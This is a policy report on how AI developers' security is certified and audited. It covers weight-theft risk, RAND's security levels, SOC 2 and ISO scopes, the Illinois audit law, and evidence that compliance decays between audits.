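# Periodic security certification and continuous assurance for AI developers

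## What is being certified, and for whom

In security certification, an outside body checks an organisation's safeguards against a written standard and attests that they meet it. AI developers go through it much as banks and cloud providers do. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) noted in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic obtain ISO certificates (which attest conformity with an international standard) and SOC 2 reports (accountants' reports on a service company's safeguards), and announce them on web pages called trust centres.

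A certificate of this kind describes a developer's security on a date or over a past period, but people rely on it until the next audit. Continuous assurance is meant to give outsiders confidence in the developer's current security. This is difficult when the outsider is a customer and much harder when it is a foreign government with its own intelligence service.

### Model weights and their theft

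The main asset to protect is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief who copies the weights therefore avoids nearly all of the expense. The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the structure of the model before training, but RAND considered that harder to keep secret than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from them.

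No one can undo the theft of a model's weights. A stolen password stops working once the company changes it, but a copied model keeps working wherever the thief runs it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment with contributors from more than 30 countries, notes that when developers publish weights deliberately, hosting sites can later take the files down, but anyone who has stored a copy keeps it. The same is true of stolen weights, and the thief can remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests without risking a reputation or licence. For certification, this means that a one-night lapse in security can matter more than the rest of the year, because if an intruder copies the weights while a security control is down, repairing it the next morning protects only later models.

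According to the same report, there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND did count one leak, arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing press accounts about Meta and the French company Mistral. The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

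Protecting model weights takes several kinds of work at once. RAND listed 38 ways to steal them, grouped into nine categories, and found real-world precedents for the great majority.

Access control determines who can access the weights and how. Most staff who work with a model never need to read the raw file, so a developer can give them a software interface that lets them use the weights without copying them. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have fuller access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

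Network limits rely on the large size of model weights. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, and a connection limited to one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days to move one terabyte. Some of the experts thought such caps were extremely useful, but others thought they were ineffective and severely disruptive to legitimate use.

Physical security covers guards, locked data centres and searches for planted devices. RAND mentioned a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the machine it is plugged into. Attackers can also get in through staff, by bribing them, extorting them or having a spy apply for a job. Suppliers are another risk, since a developer runs other companies' software on other companies' hardware.

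Strength in one of these areas does not make up for weakness in another. If a developer protects the main copy of its model weights well but keeps another copy on a poorly guarded server, an attacker can steal the weights from that server. Auditors who don't know about the second copy will report no problem.

Auditors can locate model weights more easily than algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better. AI developers guard both, but the insights sit in code, in documents and in people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give some of them away. A finding that the weights are secure does not show whether the insights are also protected.

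### RAND's five security levels

A developer's security has to be described in relation to particular attackers. After interviewing about thirty experts, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that a system can probably withstand. For each level, RAND also described a benchmark, which lists the measures it estimated to be the minimum. Every benchmark includes all the measures of the levels below it.

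| Level | Attackers the system can probably withstand | Some of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, logs of all sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
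| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, employee integrity tests, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network (except in production use), near-total control over suppliers, eight independent layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and warned that the benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The warning matters for certification because meeting a benchmark is a different kind of claim from reaching a security level. An auditor can check whether two people must approve each access to the weights, but whether the whole arrangement would stop an intelligence service is a forecast on which RAND's experts disagreed. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system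 could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Many of the measures are also routines that someone has to keep up. The SL1 benchmark includes "moderately frequent" software updates, SL2 frequent ones, and SL3 very frequent ones, along with regular comparison of live systems against an approved configuration. A developer can meet the SL3 benchmark in March and miss it in April simply because its updates fell behind schedule.

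Estimates of the leading companies' security are rough. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, put them at about SL3, which is good enough against criminals and insiders but not nation-states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security varies across the industry and that some developers have made no public security commitments. If SL3 is about right, even an accurate certificate would confirm to a capable foreign intelligence service that it could probably break in.

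### Checking, reporting and grounds for belief

A control is a single technical or organisational safeguard that an audit can check. The right-hand column of the table lists controls. Security posture is the actual state of an organisation's defences at a given moment. *Security Status*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes people and policies in posture alongside hardware and software, as well as the ability to react "as the situation changes". Posture is thus broader than any list of controls, and it changes over time.

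The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with relevant standards, policies or procedures. The organisation's own staff or an independent outside assessor may carry it out. A certificate documents a favourable result. Developers usually receive point-in-time certification, meaning that the assessor finds that controls met a standard on a particular date or over a completed period, and others rely on that finding until the next audit.

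Continuous monitoring is frequent, mostly automated checking of controls by the organisation that runs them. NIST's *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* entry explains that "continuous" means at a frequency "sufficient to support risk-based security decisions", which might be every minute for one control and every quarter for another. The organisation makes these decisions itself, to manage its own risks.

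NIST's *Security Assurance* entry gives several definitions, of which the most useful here is "grounds for justified confidence" that a security claim has been or will be achieved. Continuous assurance therefore means that an outsider continues to have justified confidence, which requires both monitoring and a reason to trust the results.

People often use the word "continuous" without distinguishing three activities: checking often, reporting often, and giving an outsider grounds for belief. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* separates the first two, listing the ongoing assessment of controls and the reporting of posture to management as different outcomes. A developer can do either one without the other. If a developer runs a script every hour that lists the accounts able to read the weights, it is checking often, but nobody outside learns anything if the results stay with the security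 team. Another developer might send its customers a daily page of green ticks generated from a quarterly scan, so the results they see could be up to three months old.

Suppose a developer runs hourly checks and publishes hourly reports. An outsider who opens the page at midnight knows only what the developer's server sent at midnight. The script may cover only some of the machines, it may have crashed and left the last good result on display, or someone may have altered it. Checking and reporting more often removes none of these doubts. To resolve them, the outsider needs an independent way to verify the process, such as an assessor who has examined the script and can see its raw output. Infrequent assessments can also provide strong grounds for belief, but mainly about the period they cover. An assessor who spends one week a year inside the company has good reason to believe something about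 that week, and much weaker reason to believe it about the rest of the year.

The hardest case for an audit is a company that lies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, given the record of self-assessment in other industries. They proposed four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit gives. The top level would let auditors rule out material deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that it was not yet feasible.

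### Who relies on the result

Brundage and colleagues named users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the parties who need to know whether a developer's safeguards exist. Investors and insurers are in roughly the same position as customers, since they are deciding whether to do business with the company and on what terms. Together they form one group, regulators a second and foreign governments a third. The groups differ in what they can do when they have doubts.

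Customers can refuse to buy from a supplier with poor security, and the largest can formalise this, as the US government does with FedRAMP, its programme for authorising cloud services for federal use. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches an extension of FedRAMP to AI developers, with regular vulnerability scans, incident reports and periodic audits by an outside assessor. A developer that fell short would have to correct the fault or risk losing its authorisation.

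A regulator can compel developers to cooperate. In the strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues outlined, which would need a new act of Congress, a government body would inspect developers in person, run its own test attacks on their systems, collect quarterly risk reports and protect whistleblowers. It could also impose penalties or suspend operations. These powers give a company reason to answer truthfully and help the regulator find out when it hasn't.

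A foreign government can do none of this, because it has no authority over the developer and usually no contract worth cancelling. It may still have a good reason to want assurance. If two states agreed on who may hold or deploy certain models, a theft by a third party would undo the agreement for both. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, mentions multilateral verification among the uses of strong weight security. It also warns that a rival that stole weights could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage. This complicates verification, because the state asking for assurance may also be the one most likely to steal the weights.

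At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, the former homeland security official Frank Cilluffo said that China's Ministry of State Security would today be looking at "frontier model companies", the firms with the most capable AI, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). David Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, said that China's intelligence apparatus "has every reason" to pursue innovation into private firms, including AI labs. Both were arguing for more counterintelligence work, and neither statement documents a theft of weights. A Chinese developer asked to open its defences to American inspectors would be suspicious too. RAND cited a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

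Suppose all three readers open the same certificate in June. It states that throughout the previous calendar year, every access to the servers holding a developer's weights required two people's approval, and that an independent assessor tested this and found no exceptions.

A hospital that wants to buy the developer's chatbot learns from the certificate that the company takes care and has submitted to a check. The hospital assumes good faith, which is reasonable for its purposes because the developer wants to keep its customers and is unlikely to fake a year of approvals. For the same purposes, the hospital can treat evidence from June as a good enough guide to December.

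The regulator uses the same page as a starting point. If it has questions about the five months since December, it can demand the logs or send its own testers.

A rival state would first ask which servers the certificate covers. RAND identified five settings in which weights need protection, from training and research to copies that run on a customer's own premises, and the certificate may cover only one. The state would also ask who chose the assessor, who paid, and whether the developer's government pressured any of them. It would assume that deceit is possible, because it might consider deceit itself in the same position. Each honest answer would reassure it a little, but would also help someone steal the weights by revealing details such as where the copies are, who can approve access, or which safeguard has been failing.

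The example leaves two questions. The first is how long a finding such as "no exceptions" stays true after the assessment. Brundage and colleagues warned that an audit's conclusions can become misleading "within days or weeks". Gomez and colleagues judged that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date quickly, findings about governance slowly, and findings about the systems around the model, including the protection of weights, at a rate in between. Both papers offer expert judgements, not measured rates.

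The other question is whether anyone could give a rival state better evidence than the certificate. That evidence would have to be current and convince a suspicious state without helping it break in. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that it might come from a purpose-built device that would keep custody of the weights in hardware. Because the device would be simpler than an ordinary AI chip, it might be easier to prove correct.

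## How a periodic audit reaches its verdict

The hospital, the regulator and the rival state in the June example all read the same finding, that an assessor tested a two-person approval rule over a year and found no exceptions. Before an assessor can write that, someone has to choose a standard, decide which systems it applies to, pick the evidence and test it. Each choice narrows what the finding means. For these audits, OpenAI and Anthropic both use SOC 2, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants maintains, and ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

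### From a standard to a finding

SOC 2 auditors assess a company against criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is required, and the company decides whether to add the others. The criteria set objectives, such as restricting access to protected information, and the company designs its own controls to meet them. One developer might require two approvals for each access to its model weights, while another might require one approval and a daily review of the log, and both could pass.

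ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for a management system. It requires a company to assess its risks, choose controls, assign responsibility for them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex to the 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and the company must explain in a "Statement of Applicability" which of them it uses and why it leaves out the rest.

SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 are both flexible. Flexible rules suit unusual organisations better than detailed ones do, but the auditor has to judge how much security is enough, and that judgement is subjective. Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes, in fields from nuclear power to health care, and found that detailed rules were easier to understand and enforce. Some interviewees thought such rules too rigid, and one expert warned that companies tick the boxes and assume they are secure. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001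 specifies a class of attacker, so a pass under either doesn't correspond to any of RAND's five security levels.

The company next describes the system under audit, including its products, machines, staff and sites. The auditor tests only what this description covers. AI developers often run their models on other companies' computers, and SOC 2 allows a company to leave a supplier's controls out of its own report if it discloses the omission. A reader who wants to know who can enter the data centre then needs the supplier's report, which has its own scope and dates.

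The auditor then gathers evidence. Suppose staff accessed the weight servers 10,000 times during the year. The auditor asks for a list of these accesses, checks that it is complete, and draws a sample. Samples are usually small, and 25 is a common size for a control that operates many times a day. If 5% of the accesses lacked a second approval, the chance that a random sample of 25 would include none of them is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. If 1% lacked it, the chance is about 78%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one fault at that rate, the auditor would need to examine about 300 accesses.

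A short lapse is harder still to find, even though one is enough for a thief to steal model weights. If the rule failed on a single night and the auditor examined 25 nights chosen at random from the year, the chance of including that night would be 25 in 365, or about 7%. A finding of "no exceptions" is therefore good evidence that the rule usually worked, but not that it never failed.

For each access in the sample, the auditor finds the log entry and the matching request, and confirms that two different people approved the request before the access began. The auditor may also watch an engineer try to open the file with only one approval, to see whether the system blocks the attempt. When software enforces the rule, one such test can be enough for the whole period, provided the auditor also checks who could have changed the settings and whether anyone did. Neither framework requires the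 auditor to attack the system, though a company may hire penetration testers separately to do that.

A SOC 2 auditor reports each control, its test and the result, and gives an overall opinion. The opinion can be favourable despite exceptions, if the auditor thinks they were too few to matter or that another control made up for them. Readers therefore need the full report, which companies usually share only with customers. An ISO auditor records "nonconformities", and the company must correct any major one before it can receive the certificate. The certificate lists the standard, scope and dates, but no test results.

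### Dates, periods and three-year certificates

A SOC 2 Type I report covers a single date, and a Type II report covers a past period, usually three months to a year. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is valid for three years. The certifying body returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit of only part of the system, and carries out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate.

| Document | What a reader can conclude | What remains open |
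|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | On the stated date, the controls existed and their design was suitable | Whether staff followed them the week before or the week after |
| SOC 2 Type II | Over the stated period, the controls worked well enough to meet the criteria, apart from any listed exceptions | Whether they still work, and whether a short lapse escaped the sample |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Within the stated scope, the company runs a working process for finding and treating security risks | Whether a particular control worked on any given day of the three years |

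Of the three, Type II gives the strongest evidence that a particular safeguard operated, but it covers only a past period. A SOC 2 report has no expiry date, and customers tend to rely on one for about a year after the period it covers ends. During that time, the company may send them a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed. The auditor does not check this letter, so customers have only the company's word for those months.

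### What the AI developers' certificates cover

On its *Trust Portal*, OpenAI announces a SOC 2 Type II report covering July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. The previous report covered January to June 2025, so there is no gap between the two periods. The auditor examined controls for security, availability, confidentiality and privacy.

By early December 2026, the newest evidence in OpenAI's latest report was more than five months old. If the company keeps to a yearly cycle, the next report cannot appear before July 2027, so on 30 June 2027 customers would still be relying on evidence between one and two years old.

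For its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports and certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. It refers users of its consumer products to a separate page.

It is harder to establish whether any of this covers the places where the developers train models and store weights. Both companies describe the scope by customer product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a matrix dated July 28, lists eight business products under SOC 2 Type II and two ISO standards. Six of them, including ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding assistant Codex, have a tick for all three. The matrix does not include research clusters or weight storage. A company's own product lists can also differ. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page names only three services under ISO/IEC 27001, so a careful customer would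 check the certificate, which OpenAI makes public, for the exact scope.

According to the same page, an auditor evaluated "the infrastructure supporting" the programming interface and business products. The machines that serve a model to customers must hold a copy of its weights, so the audit probably covered some machines that hold weights. But the auditor may not have tested defences against weight theft. The controls might have been mainly for keeping one customer's data separate from another's, and only the full report would show which controls they were. The public evidence for Anthropic is similar. TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), a document from the scheme Texas uses to approve cloud services for state agencies, places Claude for Enterprise within production systems that had a SOC 2 Type II assessment. "Production" ordinarily means the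 systems that serve customers, rather than those researchers use to train the next model.

Two of OpenAI's other listings look broader than they are. Its ISO/IEC 42001 system covers "products and models", but that standard concerns AI management in general and does not replace a security audit. The company also lists a STAR Level 1 entry, labelled "Self-Assessment", in a registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

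Government approval can leave the same gap. OpenAI has federal authorisation for versions of its products, but Mitch and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that developers could reach federal users through already-approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls to their own development environments. A developer's most valuable asset may be an unreleased model that exists only in those environments. Brundage and colleagues argued for auditing the whole company because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer.

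The commercial certificates are still useful to a customer who wants a relevant auditor's view of whether OpenAI handles business data carefully. But a regulator or foreign government concerned about model weights would be relying on an audit whose public scope does not mention them.

### Audit duties in law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. It was the third state law to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, after California's and New York's, and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, but the audit requirement begins a year later, so no developer has yet had to undergo an audit under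 it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires companies to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage catastrophic risks. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Weight security is therefore explicitly part of what the auditor examines, while the public scope of the commercial certificates does not explicitly include it.

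The bill does not set a minimum level of security. The company describes its own approach in a framework, and the auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow that framework. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A developer that promised SL2 protection and delivered it could pass, while one that promised SL4 and fell slightly short might not. Because they are audited each year against their own promises, companies could be tempted to promise less, although they must publish a justification for any material change to the framework.

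The auditor gets access to unredacted material, but the developer may insist on review at its own offices and forbid note-taking or copying. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact material for cybersecurity reasons, so the public may learn least about the part of the audit that concerns theft.

The bill requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the definition includes theft of model weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". An intelligence service that copied the weights and kept them for its own use might never trigger this clause. The yearly audit might therefore be the only time the law brings an outsider close to evidence of a theft.

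According to Latham & Watkins, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fine is $1 million the first time a developer breaks it and $3 million after that. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit duty covers. A critical audit report might cost a developer more in lost customers than in fines.

Federal law could still displace the Illinois regime. President Trump had ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, from June 2026, found no indication that the White House had challenged one in court. A draft federal bill would impose similar duties on frontier developers. Before Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* called the draft's prospects uncertain, partly because of disagreement over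 whether it should override state law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. Illinois based much of its law on SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the mandatory independent audit as one of the main additions. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement too, but the state dropped it after months of negotiation that, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, industry heavily influenced.

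In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must define a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders, outsiders not backed by a state, and any other attackers they expect. This is closer to RAND's approach than anything in SOC 2, because it ties the safeguards to the attackers they are meant to stop. The code also requires qualified independent evaluators, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, but for testing what a model can do rather than whether someone can steal it.

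### RAND's models of compliance

In a report for RAND, Mitch and colleagues described four approaches that a fuller regime might take. Three of them would end in an outside verdict on a developer's security.

The strictest regime, government inspections, would need an act of Congress. Developers would register their models, and a regulator would sort them by the computing power used in training. A developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Illinois, would face regular audits and government penetration tests and would have to show that it could defend against nation-states. Between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations, it would face yearly audits, and below 10²³ it could certify itself. The baseline controls would roughly match SL3, and further standards would aim for SL3 to SL4. A developer that failed might have 30 days to fix a critical fault and 90 days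 to fix a moderate one. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by, for instance, $5 million a day, up to a cap such as 2% of annual revenue.

The second approach would extend FedRAMP and rely on the government's power as a customer. A programme office would decide how sensitive the intended use was, and the developer would hire an accredited assessor and submit a security plan. Authorisation might last two years, with a reassessment after major changes to the model. The sensitivity tiers map onto RAND's levels: SL1 to SL3 for ordinary personal and financial data, SL4 for data such as law enforcement records, and SL5 for secret and top secret material. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024, so it might be some time before any developer qualifies for the top tier.

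An industry consortium could run a third scheme, in which developers help to write the standards, accredited auditors check that developers meet them, and a public registry shows who has passed. Its weakness is enforcement, because a company can leave or refuse to join. The American electricity industry had a voluntary regime of this kind, and some companies did not fully follow its standards. In 2005 Congress gave the industry body power to penalise companies that did not comply.

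The fourth approach is self-regulation with government help, such as shared intelligence about attackers and access to government penetration testers. It might improve security, but it would produce no certificate for anyone to rely on.

Mitch and colleagues rated the first approach high for security and likely compliance, the second medium, the third medium-low and the fourth low. The burden on industry decreases in roughly the same order. These ratings are judgements based on interviews and on industries quite unlike AI. Illinois's audits have the force of law, but a private auditor conducts them and the developer writes much of the standard, so they do not fit neatly into any of the four approaches.

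### The case for periodic audits, and how they fail

The best argument for outside audits comes from cases where regulators and government departments relied on self-assessment. The US Department of Defense at first let its contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of them and found that some lacked multifactor authentication and others managed known vulnerabilities badly. The department now requires independent assessments for many contracts. American health regulators also relied mainly on self-assessment for years, then audited a sample of organisations and found widespread noncompliance. Mitch and colleagues concluded from such cases that even well-intentioned organisations may fall short without independent checks. The cases show that audits uncover faults, but not how long organisations stay compliant afterwards.

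A visit also allows checks that are hard to automate. An auditor can interview an engineer away from a manager, compare the security plan with what people actually do, and ask why three people have an access right that only one needs. Understanding the answer may take days. Brundage and colleagues would keep periodic deep assessments for what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and use automated monitoring for what changes fast, such as system configurations.

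Another reason to audit periodically is that skilled auditors are scarce, and an office that tries to watch every organisation may not watch any of them closely. The US health department oversees more than a million organisations under its data protection rules, and at one point had only 60 investigators. But there are few frontier AI developers, so a regulator could examine each of them thoroughly.

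The first weakness of these audits is that the company being examined usually chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois bill forbids the two to have a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. Auditors still have an incentive to be lenient, because the developer hires an auditor every year and may not rehire one it finds too strict. Brundage and colleagues proposed disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. They also proposed a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for the accounting firms that audit public companies.

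A 2026 dispute showed why auditors' work might itself need checking. An anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The allegations remain unproven, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) acknowledges, but it warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications could be liable. Whether or not the allegations are true, customers have little way to tell from a well-formatted report whether anyone did the tests it describes.

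Audits can also be too narrow or use outdated criteria, so an auditor can apply the standard perfectly and still miss what an attacker would do. A 2024 review by the US health department's inspector general found that the department's data protection audits were too narrow to assess properly how well organisations protected electronic health records. The US government had not updated the cybersecurity guidance in its chemical plant security programme for more than a decade, and some plants considered the standards irrelevant to them.

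Finally, the company usually knows when the auditor is coming, so it can catch up on software updates, remove old accounts and rehearse its staff in the weeks before the visit. SOC 2 Type II makes this harder than Type I because the auditor can ask for records from any month of the period. If nobody gave a required approval in February, the company will have difficulty producing an honest record of it in June. Random or unannounced audits also help, and the health department has used them. But after any audit, even an unannounced one, the staff who worked on it go back to other work.

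## How security weakens between inspections

An auditor's finding can stop being true for four reasons. Settings and permissions drift from what the company approved. Someone discovers a flaw in software the company has not changed. The company makes a deliberate change, such as opening a new computing cluster or taking on a supplier. And staff relax once the auditor has left. These causes work at different speeds, and checking more often helps much more with some than with others.

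### Four causes of decay

Drift is the unplanned divergence of a system from its approved configuration. An engineer opens a network connection to fix an outage and forgets to close it. A researcher changes teams but keeps access to the old team's weight server. Security weakens over weeks and months as these slips accumulate. Nobody appears to have published a figure in days for how fast this happens. The closest evidence comes from Verizon, an American telecoms company that also assesses other companies' security. Its *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* found that fewer than half of organisations could stop controls from falling out of place "within a few months" of passing an assessment. Automated checks suit drift well because a script can compare live settings with the approved ones every hour.

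A server can become insecure overnight, without any change to the machine, when someone discovers a flaw that lets them break in. The company usually can't anticipate this because the discovery happens elsewhere, and a script that compares settings will still show a match.

Deliberate changes affect security immediately. A new cluster may go online with its factory settings, a new supplier gets a connection into the network, and a new employee gets a login. An AI agent that writes code or runs experiments also needs credentials, and anyone who steals them can do whatever the agent could do. Hackers have already been stealing the tokens that give access to AI services, according to *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026). The faster a company grows, the more often it adds clusters, suppliers, staff and agents. An audit of the year to June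 can't cover a cluster that opened in July. But a company knows about its own changes in advance, and could have an assessor examine a new cluster before putting any model weights on it.

Security effort drops after an audit and picks up before the next one, and the decline shows over weeks or months. In 2015, Reuters' *Majority of Global Merchants Fall Short on Card Data Security Compliance* reported that most companies tended to upgrade their security hardware and software only as an assessment approached. This decline also makes the other problems worse, because staff take longer to install patches and don't go back to close the connection from Friday evening.

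### Verizon's interim checks

The best direct measurement of decay comes from companies that handle payment cards. Card issuers require them to meet PCI DSS, a data security standard with 12 main requirements, and an assessor validates this every year. Verizon collects reports from interim checks done some months before the yearly validation is due. Nearly all of the companies had passed a previous validation, so the share that still meet every requirement at the interim check roughly indicates how many have kept up their defences since.

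That share has usually been low. It was 11.1% in 2012. Verizon (2015) then reported that nearly 80% of companies had failed the interim check, which leaves about 20%. The same release put at 29% the share of companies that were still fully compliant less than a year after validation, so the two figures evidently rest on different counts. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives the later years:

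| Year of the check | Companies that met every requirement | Average share of requirements failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The rises and falls are weaker evidence than they look, because the sample kept changing. In 2015 Verizon's own assessors supplied all the data, which came from Fortune 500 companies and large multinationals, with 55% from the Americas. Other assessment firms began to contribute with the 2019 edition. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* described a database of about 2,400 reports, growing by about 400 a year. According to American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount*, the figure for 2019 was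 based on 334 reports from 60 countries. The pandemic then reduced the supply of reports. The percentages for 2022 imply a sample of about 34 companies, and those for 2023 imply about 63, of which nine met every requirement.

Compliance also varied by region. In 2018, 69.6% of companies in the Asia-Pacific region met every requirement, compared with 20.4% in the Americas. Asia-Pacific's share of the data grew from 9.3% in 2019 to 23% in 2020, and Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) acknowledged that this probably explained the jump to 43.4%. Verizon suggested that compliance dropped in 2023 because companies were busy preparing for a heavily revised version of the standard, which also brought their systems under closer scrutiny. Assessors have used the new version since 2024, so later figures will not be directly comparable.

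Verizon also sells consulting on the problems it reports. Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) blamed the fall to 27.9% on business leaders' lack of long-term strategy, which Verizon's consultants help companies address. The 2019 summary told companies in the Americas that there was "more than a 75% chance" they needed support, and the release announcing the 2024 edition promoted Verizon's consulting services. The chief technology officer of the body that maintains the standard said it had no visibility into the survey results, according to *Council CTO on Verizon’s 2018 Payment Security Report* (Goodspeed, 2018). Verizon wrote in 2024 that bias "undoubtedly exists" in the data and that it did not know what share of the world's assessments the data covered.

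The series is still useful despite these problems. A sales motive might lead Verizon to dramatise a bad year, but it would not easily explain why, in every year except 2016 and 2017, most companies that had passed an assessment failed at least one requirement at the next check. It is harder to classify these failures, because some of the faults may have existed when the company last passed, and the earlier assessor may have missed them. The reports also don't separate drift from new flaws, deliberate changes or relaxed effort. Verizon mentions staff changes and mergers as possible causes, but has not measured how much each contributes.

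### Failing a check and being open to theft

The share of companies that meet every requirement can be a misleading measure of card security on its own, because a single failure excludes a company. Based on the 2023 data, each company faced roughly 450 separate checks, and the average company failed 4.5% of them, or about 20. Between 2019 and 2023, the share of companies that met every requirement halved, even though the average share of failed requirements fell from 7.7% to 4.5%.

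Many of these faults do not let anyone in. One of the 12 requirements covers written policies, and a company with an outdated policy can still have a well-defended server. An overdue vulnerability scan does not change the machines, but the company knows less about them. Verizon calls failures of individual controls "largely inevitable" and says they should be brief. A well-designed system has several layers, so a thief who gets past one still has to get past the others.

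Among the card data breaches Verizon investigated from 2016 to 2018, none of the companies met all 12 requirements at the time, even those with a signed attestation that they did. This suggests that lapses and breaches are associated, and that such an attestation may be unreliable. But investigators look harder for lapses when they know a breach has occurred, and in most years the majority of companies fail the same test without a known breach. In 28.7% of the investigations, Verizon could not trace the breach to a failure to meet any particular requirement.

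Some controls lapse more often than others. Regular security testing had the lowest compliance of any requirement in every year from 2014 to 2023, and in 2023 only 47.6% of companies still met it in full. The figures were 52.4% for secure software, which includes patching, 57.1% for authentication and 58.7% for secure configuration. By contrast, 90.5% still encrypted card data properly when sending it over public networks, and 87.3% still limited access to people who needed it. A plausible explanation is that encryption keeps working by itself once set up, while testing and patching depend on someone repeating the work every month or quarter.

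In the configuration group, companies did worst on the inventory, the list of machines that the standard applies to. They failed 25.4% of the checks on it in 2023, up from 11.4% a year earlier. This would be a serious fault at an AI developer, because a forgotten copy of the weights could sit on a server that nobody patches or checks.

### Attacks that begin before the patch

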